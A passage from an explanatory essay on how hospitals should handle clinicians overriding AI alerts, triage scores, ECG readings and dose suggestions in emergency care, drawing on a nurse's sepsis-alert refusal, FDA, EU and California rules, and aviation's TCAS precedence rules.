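# Overriding AI recommendations in emergency and critical care: what clinical guidance would need to specify

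## What it means to override an AI recommendation in an emergency

Emergency departments and intensive care units use artificial intelligence (AI) software to warn of sepsis, rank arriving patients by urgency, read scans and heart tracings, and suggest doses. An AI recommendation is any alert, score, diagnosis, triage level or dose from such a system that points to a clinical action. Overriding it means deciding against it, either by doing something else or by stopping an action the system has already started. Most rules leave the final decision with the clinician, but they seldom specify who may reject an output, how fast, and what happens next, so staff have to work that out at the bedside.

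### A refusal in Nevada

Adam Hart, a nurse for 14 years at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada, described one such moment in Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* (February 2026). A few years earlier, he was helping out in the emergency department and listening to the ambulance report on an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure when the hospital's electronic system flagged possible sepsis. Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection, and early treatment saves lives. The charge nurse, who runs the shift, told Hart to room the woman at once, take her vital signs and start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required.

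Hart examined the patient and saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone. Her kidneys were not working properly, and he warned that a rapid infusion might cause fluid to collect in her lungs. The charge nurse repeated the order because of the alert, but Hart refused. A physician who overheard the argument ordered dopamine, which raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

This is Hart's account. A hospital spokesperson said they could not comment on a specific case, and that the hospital sees AI as a tool that supports its staff's judgement and does not supersede it. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1374* (2026), an entry in a public catalogue of AI failures, is based solely on the same article and lists the alert's developer as unknown. Neither source records whether the woman had sepsis or how she fared afterwards.

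The missing diagnosis matters less than one might expect, because Hart objected to the fluids. The software pointed to sepsis, and the hospital's protocol turned that finding into an order for fluids. On Hart's reasoning, a fast infusion could have been wrong for the woman even if she had sepsis. A clinician who overrides a recommendation may therefore be rejecting the finding, or accepting it and rejecting the treatment that the hospital has attached to it. A screen with a single "reject" button does not distinguish between the two.

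The case also throws up most of the questions that a protocol has to answer:

- Who may override? Hart was a nurse on loan to the department, and the person giving the order outranked him on that shift. Elsewhere the first person to see the alert is not even in the building. The Colorado Sun reported that UCHealth, a Colorado hospital system, sends sepsis alerts to remote intensive care nurses, each watching as many as 500 patients. They can look into the room by camera, which may or may not show a catheter under a gown.
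- On what grounds? Hart relied on something he could see. Ziad Obermeyer, a health policy professor at Berkeley, told Scientific American that models never have all the data the clinician has, such as how a patient walks or answers questions.
- Within what time? A protocol needs a time limit, the longest period it allows for checking before someone must act. Hart had none to go by.
- What does the patient get instead? Refusing the fluids did nothing for the woman's blood pressure. The dopamine did that job, and only a physician could order it.
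- How does a disagreement reach someone who can settle it? This is escalation, passing the dispute to a more senior or second clinician. Here it happened because a physician was within earshot.
- What do staff write down, and who reads it? Hart's account includes no record of the refusal and no later review of the alert.

Researchers have given these questions little attention. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 empirical studies of clinicians working with AI. Eleven of the studies proposed making ways to contest or override the AI's output part of routine use, and six proposed frameworks for roles, escalation pathways and regulatory requirements.

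One refusal that turned out well, reported by the man who refused, is weak evidence for making refusal easy in general. *From AUC to Action* (Kshatri, 2026), a letter to an emergency medicine journal, cites a meta-analysis of 22 emergency department studies with 19,580 patients, in which sepsis alert systems were associated with lower mortality (risk ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.71 to 0.91). The association may not be causal, and another review cited in the letter found that the effects on quality of care varied considerably. But if even part of the association is causal, a protocol that taught staff to dismiss alerts would lead to more deaths.

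### What staff physically do when they override

The flag in Hart's department was a warning alert, produced by software that monitors a patient's record and displays a notice when the patient's risk crosses a threshold. One current example is the Bayesian Health Sepsis Flagging Device, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared on 30 April 2026. It uses 115 items from the patient's record and displays the words "Sepsis Risk High". The clearance papers from the FDA (2026) state that clinicians should not use the flag as the sole basis for judging sepsis, and that the device controls no life-supporting equipment. Nothing happens to the patient until a person acts. Overriding the flag means leaving the sepsis orders unsigned, or cancelling them if a protocol has already started them. Each extra step that a hospital ties to the flag adds another person who must be told of the override.

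The American Medical Association's *What it takes for doctors to trust AI-triggered sepsis alerts* describes TREWS, a system whose alerts clinicians confirm. Patients with sepsis whose clinicians confirmed the alert within three hours had their first antibiotic order nearly two hours sooner. When treatment waits for confirmation, not responding to an alert has the same effect as overriding it, even if no one intended to override it.

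Triage scores sort patients on arrival. In *AI-Based Triage Decision Support*, Levin, Steinhart and colleagues (2026), some of whom work for Danaher and Radiometer, studied a system that three US emergency departments introduced between 2021 and 2023. The software predicts a patient's risk of intensive care or death, of emergency surgery, and of admission. Within seconds it shows the nurse a recommended level from 1 (most urgent) to 5, with reasons. The nurse overrides it by assigning a different number. This is the easiest kind of override, but its direction matters, because moving a patient from 4 to 2 uses up a scarce place, while moving one from 2 to 4 may send someone dangerously ill to the fast-track area.

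When AI reads an image or electrocardiogram (ECG), the result may reach several people at once. Queen of Hearts is an AI model that reads the ECG for signs of an acute heart attack and notifies clinicians. Its maker, Powerful Medical (2026), announced in September that the FDA had authorised it. In a second release that month, on a partnership with the defibrillator manufacturer corpuls, Powerful Medical (2026) said that paramedics will get the result within seconds, before they decide where to take the patient, and that the hospital's catheterisation laboratory, where cardiologists reopen blocked arteries, will also be able to see it. These are the company's descriptions of its own product, but if the system works this way, a paramedic who disagrees with the reading and drives elsewhere has only partly overridden it, because somebody still has to tell the laboratory team to stand down.

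Dose recommenders have been studied less. Only 26 of the 140 studies that Strong and colleagues reviewed concerned treatment decisions. One of them measured how often clinicians accepted or overrode the advice, how they changed doses, and how often they stopped or asked for help. A prescriber overrides a dose recommendation by ordering a different dose or leaving the current one unchanged. Because a dose is a number, a clinician can also follow the recommendation partway, for example by raising an infusion by a quarter when the software suggests doubling it. A protocol has to specify how far the ordered dose must differ from the recommended one to count as an override, or nobody will be able to count overrides later.

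Closed-loop devices, by contrast, act unless someone stops them. Scientific American mentions systems that adjust a patient's oxygen flow with little human input. Overriding such a system is a physical intervention in which a clinician switches it to manual, then chooses and monitors the flow rate, because the patient still needs oxygen.

Language-model assistants answer questions in prose. In 2025, Stanford Medicine introduced one called ChatEHR, which lets clinicians ask questions about a patient's medical record. One physician reported that it found critical information buried in a cancer patient's file. A prose answer may not come with an option to accept or reject it, so the clinician overrides it by opening the record and acting on what is there instead. If a colleague has already copied the answer into a note, someone must also correct the note.

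### Four outcomes, and two errors outside the click

A recommendation can be right or wrong for the patient in front of the clinician, and staff can follow it or not.

| | Staff follow it | Staff do not follow it |
|---|---|---|
| **Right for this patient** | Correct acceptance | Wrong rejection: overriding or ignoring correct advice |
| **Wrong for this patient** | Wrong acceptance, which human-factors papers call a commission error | Correct override |

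If the advice in Hart's case was "give this woman fluids" and he was right about her kidneys, then his refusal was a correct override, and obeying the charge nurse would have been a wrong acceptance.

The table does not cover cases where the system gives no alert. An omission error happens when staff fail to act on a problem because the software did not flag it. In the study behind the Bayesian Health clearance, 48 of the 233 hospital encounters with sepsis had no flag within 24 hours of onset. A doctor who took the missing flag as reassurance would be making an omission error, and no override procedure could catch it because there would be no recommendation to override. The protocol needs a separate rule that a missing alert is never a reason to stop looking for a problem.

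Wrong acceptances and omission errors often both result from automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated output instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. Experiments can measure how often clinicians do this.

The default action, which is what happens to the patient if nobody responds in time, determines whether an unanswered recommendation counts as accepted or rejected. Whoever sets the default therefore chooses which error will occur when staff are too busy to respond. Most warning alerts change nothing by default, so failing to respond to a correct alert counts as a wrong rejection. A closed-loop device makes its adjustment unless someone intervenes, and if the adjustment is bad, the lack of response counts as a wrong acceptance.

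Counting the errors does not show which kind is worse. The Bayesian Health device produced 1,895 flags in its study, of which 221 were correct. Its positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct, was therefore 11.7%, in a population where about 3% had sepsis. Treating every flagged patient for sepsis would have meant 1,674 wrong acceptances, a few of them in patients who did have sepsis but at another point in their stay. Ignoring every flag would have been right nearly nine times in ten, but would have meant dismissing all 221 correct warnings. This device is not unusual. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version of the Epic Sepsis Model, which 731 hospitals were using by August 2025, according to its developer. At thresholds that caught 60% of cases, the model's positive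 predictive value ranged from 13% to 26% across four health systems.

Queen of Hearts, an AI ECG reader, by contrast, detected more heart attacks than standard triage. The American College of Cardiology's *AI ECG Better Detects Severe Heart Attacks in Emergency Setting* (2025) reports on 1,032 patients for whom staff had already triggered the emergency heart attack protocol. Of the 601 who were having the type of heart attack in question, the software identified 553 from the first ECG and standard triage identified 427. The software read those ECGs after the fact, so the gains are modelled and do not establish how it would perform in live use, as the review *Artificial Intelligence for Cardiac Ischemia Detection* points out. The results still bear on what counts as a good reason to override. Another review, *Artificial Intelligence in Acute Coronary Syndromes*, cites an evaluation in which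 an AI model detected about 81% of heart attacks from a blocked artery, while the standard ECG criteria detected about 33%. A tracing's failure to meet the standard criteria would be a poor reason to reject such a model's finding, because the model is used to detect heart attacks that those criteria miss.

### Why time pressure matters

In emergency care, clinicians have only minutes to check recommendations, most of which they could check properly in an hour. A triage nurse has 3 to 5 minutes to put together the complaint, vital signs and history, according to *Perceptions and attitudes of emergency department nurses toward artificial intelligence applications*. Heslin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in emergency medicine critical care*, adds that patients may arrive unstable, with their information scattered across several records, and that clinicians may hesitate to challenge output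 that looks authoritative. Strong and colleagues list time pressure among the factors that make clinicians more likely to accept a wrong suggestion.

Checking also delays treatment, which does harm of its own, though it is unclear how much. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* associates each hour's delay in treating sepsis with a 4% increase in mortality, while CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis* reports that each hour reduces survival by as much as 8%. A five-minute check would lead to one extra death in about 3,000 septic patients on the first figure, and one in about 170 on the second. These estimates assume that about one septic patient in ten dies, as in Wong and colleagues' data, that both percentages are relative changes, and that the harm builds evenly through the hour. Anyone who sets a time limit from either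 figure should first find out which patients it came from.

Checking alerts also affects other patients. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse in California, told Scientific American that roughly half the alerts from his hospital's central monitoring team are false positives. Policy requires bedside staff to evaluate every alert, which pulls nurses away from patients already known to be at high risk.

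Not every alert needs a response within minutes, though. When the Epic model was right, its warning came a median of 1.9 to 10.3 hours before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, depending on the health system. That usually leaves time to check on the patient at the bedside. Hart's patient already had dangerously low blood pressure, and a time limit that suits an early warning would be reckless in a case like that. Staff need to know how urgent an alert is. When UC Davis Health tried out a wearable monitor on a transplant unit in 2023, nurses asked how quickly they had to respond to its alerts, and one of them, Melissa Beebe, says the leadership had few clear answers.

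Recommendations also go out of date. Heslin notes that a risk estimate made before a patient goes on a ventilator may no longer apply afterwards, and that blood pressure predictions can fail in the same way once the patient is receiving drugs to support it. Advice that was right when given may be wrong twenty minutes later, after the treatment it prompted. A protocol therefore has to specify how long a recommendation stays valid, as well as how long staff may take to check it.

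## What law and professional guidance already require

A hospital writing an override protocol can start from existing law. US device law determines which AI systems the FDA examines before sale. The EU's AI Act will give the people who oversee a high-risk system the power to override it, and from January 2027 California will require hospitals and physicians to ensure that licensed clinicians use their own judgement when AI informs care. However, most of these duties fall on manufacturers and institutions, and they offer little guidance to a nurse who must decide what to do in the first minutes after a sepsis alert.

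### Which software the FDA regulates as a device

In 2016, the US Congress removed some clinical decision support software from the legal definition of a medical device. Decision support means programs that give clinicians information or advice about a patient's care, and programs outside the definition escape the FDA's device requirements. The agency's current reading of the exemption is in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that it revised on 6 January and reissued with a correction on 29 January. The guidance is not binding, and a manufacturer may take another approach that satisfies the law. To stay outside device regulation, software must meet all four of these criteria:

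1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as an ECG machine.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about a patient or from sources such as clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health care professional, or gives them recommendations, on preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition. The FDA takes this to exclude software that issues one specific output or directive, or that replaces or directs the professional's judgement.
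4. It enables the professional to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that they do not rely primarily on those recommendations.

Much of the software in the first section fails at least one of these criteria. A program that reads an ECG waveform fails criterion 1. The FDA's list of devices includes software that detects sepsis or stroke and raises an alarm, software that detects deterioration from hourly pulse and oxygen readings, and a stroke algorithm that indicates whether to transfer a patient to a major centre. Its list of software that can go unregulated includes standard order sets for admission to critical care, and a program that reads a hospital patient's daily blood chemistry and suggests several options for intravenous fluids. Both must still meet criterion 4.

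This division applies to Adam Hart's case in Nevada. Going by the FDA's examples, the sepsis flag would be a device, while a list of guideline-based sepsis orders for a clinician to choose from could fall outside device law. FDA review of the alert would not have settled whether every flagged patient should get the fluids that Hart refused to give.

### How "time-critical" moved from criterion 3 to criterion 4

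Under the 2022 version of the guidance, software met criterion 3 only if its maker did not intend it to support time-critical decisions (C&M Health Law, *FDA Issues Final Guidance on Clinical Decision Support Software*, 2022). Critics objected that the statute contains no such condition, according to the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). In January 2026 the FDA moved urgency from its discussion of criterion 3 to criterion 4. The agency now reasons that software for a critical, time-sensitive task cannot meet criterion 4, because a clinician is unlikely to have enough time to review the basis of the recommendation.

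Lawyers disagreed about how much this changed. JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* said the FDA had retreated from using urgency and automation as factors, leaving more room for unregulated software. Covington concluded that the agency's overall approach to time-critical software had not changed. The text supports Covington. Software must meet all four criteria to avoid being classed as a device, so a program that now fails the fourth because of urgency is still a device, as it was when urgency made it fail the third.

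In the same revision, the FDA said it would not enforce device requirements against software that offers a single recommendation, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. This policy covers one kind of failure under criterion 3, but no failure under criterion 4. At a public briefing in March, published as FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), the agency's Aneesh Deoras applied the policy to a program that predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours. The program has one clinically appropriate output, but the policy does not cover it because the clinician has too little time to consider the basis for that output, so the program fails criterion 4. Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Updates Two Digital Health Final Guidance Documents* points out that the FDA never said a single recommendation satisfies criterion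 3, and that the agency may change its policy.

In at least one place, the 6 January text still listed time-critical support as a reason to fail criterion 3. Two days later, the law firm Polsinelli suggested in National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) that this "may simply have been an oversight". On 20 January, Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) instead described the FDA as considering urgency under both criteria 3 and 4. The FDA largely settled the question in Polsinelli's favour on 29 January, when it reissued the text without the wording and called the deletion a minor correction to match the earlier update. In March, FDA presenter Danielle Faruq said that urgency was "now only a consideration for criterion four".

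Some of the old phrasing remains in the examples. The FDA still says that the sepsis alarm fails "Criterion 3 or 4" because it gives a specific diagnostic output or directive and supports time-critical decisions. The most natural reading consistent with Faruq's statement is that the specific output fails criterion 3 and the urgency fails criterion 4. Law firm summaries from early or mid-January are worth checking against the later text.

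The FDA has not defined "time-critical". Cooley paraphrases the FDA's examples as covering recommendations that need an immediate response, "e.g., within 24 hours", which makes the boundary look firmer than it is. Deoras said that software predicting harm within 24 hours does not necessarily fail criterion 4, and that neither an acute care setting nor an intensive care population by itself makes software a device. An alert can stay outside device law if the clinician has time to consider its basis.

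In two pairs of examples in the guidance, the FDA's leniency depends on how soon somebody has to act on the software's output. Software that assigns patients with chronic low back pain to a care pathway can benefit from this leniency, but software that does the same for acute back pain after an injury cannot. The agency is also lenient towards a program that estimates mortality 90 days and one year after a lung transplant, but not towards one that predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements to trigger immediate escalation.

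The sepsis example is harder to fit to that principle. The FDA treats sepsis alarms as devices no matter how early they sound, but many of the Epic model's correct warnings came hours ahead, which would often leave time to look into the reasons for them. The guidance also gives no number of minutes that a hospital could adopt as its time limit.

### What the FDA says about automation bias

The FDA links automation bias to both wrongly accepted recommendations and errors of omission, and says the bias increases in urgent situations because users cannot adequately consider other information. Its only citation for this is a 2004 conference paper by M. L. Cummings, published by the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics. Cooley criticises the agency for basing a controversial point on one source that predates the widespread use of smartphones, and notes that physicians make urgent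 decisions throughout their working lives.

The complaint about the evidence is fair, but being used to deciding quickly does not show that physicians are good at catching a machine's mistakes while doing so. The FDA's position on criterion 4 would also hold even if clinicians had no bias, because even a sceptical clinician cannot examine a recommendation without time to do so.

Many hospitals treat the clinician's final decision as the safeguard against bad AI advice, which is a problem if the FDA is right to assume that clinicians cannot review the basis of that advice in an emergency. Yet in its clearance papers for the Bayesian Health sepsis flag, the FDA also told clinicians not to use the flag as the sole basis for judging sepsis. The two positions are compatible because a clinician can check the patient without checking the software. Hart could not have worked out in a minute how a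 program had weighed the items in the woman's record, but he could see a dialysis catheter. When time is short, a protocol can reasonably require clinicians to look at the patient and leave the model's reasoning for later review.

To help clinicians check the software itself, the FDA recommends that makers seeking to meet criterion 4 explain in plain language who the intended users and patients are, what inputs the program needs, and how they developed and validated the algorithm. It also recommends that the output identify missing, corrupted or unexpected data and put the most relevant details first to avoid overloading the clinician. Deoras said a language-model assistant could also qualify if it gives the professional enough information to review the basis of its answer.

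The information the FDA recommends that vendors provide suggests some initial grounds for an override. A clinician has reason to doubt a recommendation if the patient is outside the population the tool was designed for, or if a laboratory value the model needs is missing, and can confirm either in seconds. However, the FDA wrote these recommendations for software whose makers want to keep it outside device regulation, and its reasoning excludes time-critical tools from that category. A hospital buying a sepsis alert would still do well to ask the vendor for this information.

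### Disregard, override, reverse or stop in EU law

The European Union's AI Act comes closer to the act of overriding. Article 14 covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems, the category on which the Act places its heaviest duties short of a ban. Under the wording on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people assigned to oversight must be in a position to do the following:

- notice anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance;
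- stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or "disregard, override or reverse" its output;
- intervene in its operation or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure.

Article 14 mentions reversing and stopping separately, which is useful in a hospital, where a protocol may already have started fluids or a closed-loop device may be changing a patient's oxygen. It adds that a stopped system should halt in a safe state. For a credit-scoring program, that can mean switching it off, but the Act does not specify what a safe state is for a patient on oxygen, or who sets the flow rate.

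Article 14 mainly sets out what manufacturers' systems must make possible. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that this focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of over-reliance, and that the duty to enable awareness of automation bias will be hard to enforce. The criticism fits emergency care well, because a manufacturer can put a warning about automation bias in the manual and a nurse can know it, but neither controls how many patients the nurse has on a night shift.

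Article 26 sets out the hospital's own duties as a user, or deployer. As adopted in 2024, it requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. Deployers must also monitor the system's operation and keep the automatically generated logs they control for at least six months. Authority is the requirement that matters most for an override. If a hospital makes a triage nurse the overseer of a triage program but disciplines nurses who depart from its scores, it has not given that nurse the authority to oversee it.

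None of this applies yet to the systems in question. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the high-risk rules when it entered into force on 27 July 2026. There are now two dates, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains:

- **2 December 2027** for stand-alone systems in the areas that Annex III of the Act lists. The 2024 text of that annex names emergency healthcare patient triage systems, along with systems that prioritise emergency calls and dispatch.
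- **2 August 2028** for AI in products that already fall under EU product safety law. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives medical devices as an example, and Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026* specifies that this means devices which need assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that certifies products before sale.

An emergency department's triage program could therefore come under the Act eight months before its AI ECG reader does. Triage software that is also a medical device appears to fit both descriptions, so the cautious course is to plan for the earlier date.

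Two further provisions could limit how far the AI Act applies to a hospital's tools. By 2 August 2027, according to Mondaq, the European Commission must specify where medical device law already protects people at least as well as the Act, and it will limit certain requirements of the Act in those areas. According to Legal 500, a system already on the market before the high-risk rules start to apply is covered only if its design later changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities are treated separately. A private hospital that installs a triage tool in 2026 may therefore never be able to rely on Article 14 if the tool is not substantially redesigned. If the hospital wants its staff to have the power to override, stop or reverse the tool, it should write that power into the purchase contract and its own protocol.

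### California's "reasonable steps"

California has gone further than the FDA in regulating what happens after a hospital buys the software. Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes two state laws that take effect on 1 January 2027. Assembly Bill (AB) 1979 requires health facilities, clinics and physicians to take "reasonable steps" to ensure that a licensed provider exercises independent clinical judgement whenever output from an AI decision support system informs care. The definition covers predictions, classifications and recommendations that aid decisions on diagnosis, treatment or the timing of care, so it includes sepsis alerts, triage levels, ECG readings and suggested doses.

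The duty to exercise independent judgement concerns how a clinician decides, whether they accept or reject a recommendation. A physician is not exercising it if they sign every sepsis order the software proposes, or if they dismiss every alert unread because most are false. A hospital that reads the law as being only about over-reliance could encourage clinicians to dismiss alerts unread while trying to stop them from accepting every recommendation.

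AB 1979 also prohibits health care providers from using AI to independently perform clinical functions that the law reserves for licensed professionals, or to direct unlicensed staff in performing them. Tools for administrative work such as scheduling are exempt. Violations count as unprofessional conduct, so clinicians may risk their licences even though facilities share the duty. The Medical Board of California and other professional boards can enforce the law.

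How much review is enough, the law leaves open. Nothing in Holland & Knight's account ties "reasonable steps" to a number of seconds, a second opinion or a written reason. A hospital could argue that a confirmation button suffices, and a medical board could answer that a physician who clicks it forty times in a shift without opening a record has judged nothing. Several emergency situations make the question harder:

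- If Hart's argument had taken place in a California hospital in 2027, the two people in it would both have been licensed nurses. The duty to ensure independent judgement does not determine whose judgement should have prevailed.
- A closed-loop device that adjusts oxygen might count as performing a reserved clinical function on its own, or as a tool that a licensed professional has set up and is supervising.
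- In a cardiac arrest, a few seconds of review may be all that is reasonable. If so, the same few seconds would look inadequate for a warning that arrives six hours before the patient deteriorates.

Boards and courts will presumably work this out case by case. Until then, a hospital that has written instructions for checking each kind of recommendation, and evidence that staff follow them, will be in a better position than one that only reminds clinicians that the decision is theirs. The new laws offer less reassurance to clinicians who override AI, since Governor Newsom vetoed AB 2575, which would have prohibited retaliation for declining to rely on AI.

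The other law, Senate Bill (SB) 503, addresses bias. It uses the same definition of a decision support system and applies to developers and deployers, including health care providers. Both must make reasonable efforts to identify systems that pose a foreseeable risk of worse access, care or outcomes for people because of characteristics such as race, sex or age, and must take reasonable steps to reduce that risk. Developers must give deployers a statement of the system's intended uses and foreseeable risks, with documentation of the training data, how well the data represent different groups, how the system performed, and how to use and monitor it. Deployers must monitor the system's effects and respond to problems.

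SB 503 will give protocol writers useful material, although it does not address overrides. If the documentation shows that a developer trained a sepsis model on few patients with kidney failure, staff have a better reason than general unease about AI to question its output for a dialysis patient. Overrides can also help with the monitoring duty. If clinicians override the same triage tool far more often for elderly women than for other patients, either the tool or the staff may be misjudging those women, and someone has to review the cases to find out which.

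### Voluntary guidance

Two widely applicable professional guidance documents supply only some of the clinical detail that statutes omit. The World Health Organization (WHO), in its *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2021), states that humans should remain in control of medical decisions and that clinicians should be able to override an AI system. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry and health system group, published *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* in September 2025. Its seven elements are governance, privacy and transparency, data security, quality monitoring, voluntary reporting of safety events, assessment of risk and bias, and training.

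A hospital can use the Joint Commission text to decide which committee is responsible for an AI system and how to monitor its performance over time, but none of the text's seven elements covers overriding a single recommendation. The WHO text includes overriding as a principle for all health systems, which is too general to specify what a respiratory therapist should do when an oxygen controller malfunctions.

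### What the texts leave to the hospital

The table below compares the texts on the six things a bedside protocol has to specify. "Partly" means a text contains something a hospital could build on. The California rows are based on Holland & Knight's summary.

| Text | Who may override | Grounds | Time limit | Default action | Record | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA decision support guidance | No; it presumes a professional's own judgement | Partly: makers should disclose intended patients and missing data | No | No | No | No |
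| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Yes: the people assigned to oversight | No | No | Partly: a stopped system halts in a safe state | No | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Partly: overseers need competence, training and authority | No | No | No | Partly: system logs for at least six months | Partly: monitoring of the system |
| California AB 1979 | Partly: a licensed provider must exercise judgement | No | No | No | No | No |
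| California SB 503 | No | Partly: developers disclose risks and training data | No | No | No | Partly: monitoring for biased effects |
| Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI | No | No | No | No | Partly: reports of safety events | Partly: quality monitoring |
| WHO | Partly: clinicians | No | No | No | No | No |

The time limit column is empty and the default action column is nearly empty, because legislators writing one rule for border control, recruitment and hospital triage cannot choose a number of minutes that suits them all. But if the hospital does not choose the time limit and the default action deliberately, both will depend on the software's settings and the staffing that night.

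The texts give more detail on who may override an AI recommendation, though they are mostly written as if one competent person were using one machine. They do not provide for a dispute between two qualified people, like the one between Hart and his charge nurse.

The table has more entries on record and review than on time limits, but those entries concern the system as a whole. An automatic log can show that an alert fired at 02:14. Unless someone designs it to, it will not show that a nurse refused the fluids at 02:16 because of a catheter, or that a physician agreed. A hospital could meet every requirement in the table and still not know how many of last month's overrides were right.

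## How aviation decides when a pilot may reject an automated instruction

Aviation has had to settle two questions that health law leaves open: how long a person may take to respond to a machine, and which to follow when the machine and a qualified colleague disagree. The rules for the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which gives pilots instructions for avoiding another aircraft, cover both in a few lines, and pilots must nearly always obey the system. On the Boeing 737 MAX, by contrast, crews had to realise that an automatic system was wrong and stop it.

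### What TCAS tells pilots, and how fast they must act

TCAS works independently of air traffic control, using signals from other aircraft's altitude-reporting transponders. It can issue a traffic advisory, which helps the crew spot the other aircraft and prepare, or a resolution advisory, which instructs the pilot to climb, descend, level off or keep within a range of vertical speeds. According to RASG-PA's *Use of the Traffic Collision Avoidance System (TCAS)* (2024), guidance from an aviation safety group for the Americas, resolution advisories usually come 15 to 35 seconds before the aircraft would be closest. TCAS has no link to the autopilot except on some Airbus aircraft, so on most flights the aircraft does not respond to a resolution advisory until the pilot moves the controls.

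The pilot has five seconds to respond to the first resolution advisory. TCAS recalculates every second and may strengthen or reverse the instruction if the other aircraft moves unexpectedly. The pilot then has 2.5 seconds to respond to the new instruction, a figure that the FAA's *TTP Industry Alert Bulletin* (2022) also gives to crews in the United States. TCAS calculates a manoeuvre that will be sufficient if the pilot starts within these limits, so a pilot who deliberates for ten seconds is flying a manoeuvre calculated for an earlier situation.

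The legal text in UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)* requires pilots to follow a resolution advisory immediately, even against a controller's instruction, unless doing so would jeopardise the safety of the aircraft. Combined with RASG-PA's guidance, it gives this order of precedence:

1. warnings of a stall, wind shear or approaching ground;
2. the resolution advisory;
3. the controller's instructions, and the pilot's own view of the traffic.

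The controller ranks below TCAS because, when both aircraft carry the system, the two units coordinate to send one aircraft up and the other down. *ATC Avoiding Instructions Opposite to TCAS RA* explains that this coordination fails if one pilot obeys the controller instead. The pilot's eyesight also ranks below TCAS because the aircraft in view may not be the one that triggered the advisory, or may not be the only one.

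The exceptions are narrow, and a pilot who cannot follow an advisory still must not manoeuvre against it. Designers have also built one exception into the system. *AIRHILT* (2025), a paper on detecting conflicts between aircraft, notes that TCAS is designed to withhold resolution advisories at low altitude.

A controller may unknowingly contradict an advisory, so ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, requires pilots to tell the controller when an advisory prevents them from following an instruction. Pilots must deviate no further than necessary and return to their clearance once the conflict is over. Until they report doing so, the controller may not try to change their flight path.

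### Überlingen, 2002

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev and a DHL cargo Boeing were converging at the same altitude near Überlingen in southern Germany. The controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Code7700's *Case study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, on a pilot training site, includes a cockpit timeline that shows the crew pushing the nose down at 21:34:56, just as the onboard collision-avoidance system (TCAS) issued an instruction to climb. Three seconds later the copilot pointed out the TCAS instruction. The pilot in command answered that the controller was guiding them down, and the copilot asked, "descend?"

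At 21:35:02 the Tupolev pilot at the controls pulled back, and the descent stopped getting steeper. Then the controller, who did not know about the TCAS advisory, repeated his instruction to descend, and the Tupolev kept descending. The DHL crew was also descending, as TCAS had told them to. The two aircraft collided about half a minute later, killing all 71 people on board.

ICAO had circulated training objectives in August 1997 under which a pilot who receives conflicting instructions from a controller and TCAS should follow the TCAS resolution advisory. But Germany's accident investigators, the BFU, concluded in 2004 that the rules and manuals from ICAO, national authorities, the manufacturer and airlines were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's operations manual described the controller's instructions as the main protection and TCAS as an additional aid.

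The Tupolev crew followed the controller's plan, while the DHL crew followed the TCAS plan. The controller had not told the DHL crew to change altitude, so the controller's plan might have worked if they had stayed level. The TCAS plan would probably have worked if the Tupolev had climbed, so it is too simple to say that the machine was right and the human wrong. Hospitals can create the same conflict with two sound documents, such as a sepsis protocol that calls for rapid fluids and a kidney care plan that restricts them. If neither document specifies which one takes priority, the bedside nurse has to ask, as the Tupolev copilot did, which instruction to follow.

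### How often pilots comply

The order of precedence is now clear, but pilots often fail to follow advisories correctly. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022), a study for the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, examined a year of radar data from busy European airspace. It found 1,176 first advisories that lasted at least eight seconds and assessed most of them by two methods. Method A checked whether the aircraft had reached the required vertical speed. Method B also allowed for the pilot's reaction time and how quickly the aircraft could change speed.

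| Response eight seconds after the advisory | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Followed | 38% | 55% |
| Too weak | 24% | 31% |
| No response | Not a separate category | 9% |
| Opposite | 34% | 1% |
| Excessive | 5% | 4% |

The gap in the "opposite" row arises largely because the two methods define an opposite response differently. Many of these aircraft were climbing or descending fast when TCAS told them to level off. Method A counted an aircraft as opposite if it was still climbing after eight seconds, even if its climb was slowing. Eight seconds is also slightly too short for pilots who respond correctly, because after a five-second reaction, an aircraft in level flight needs another 3.1 seconds to reach the usual descent rate of 1,500 feet per minute. Michalski and Drozdowski suspect that Method A exaggerates the number of opposite responses, but they would need data recorded on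 board to confirm it. IATA, the airlines' trade association, chose Method B for the compliance measures it planned to add to its data service for airlines in 2025.

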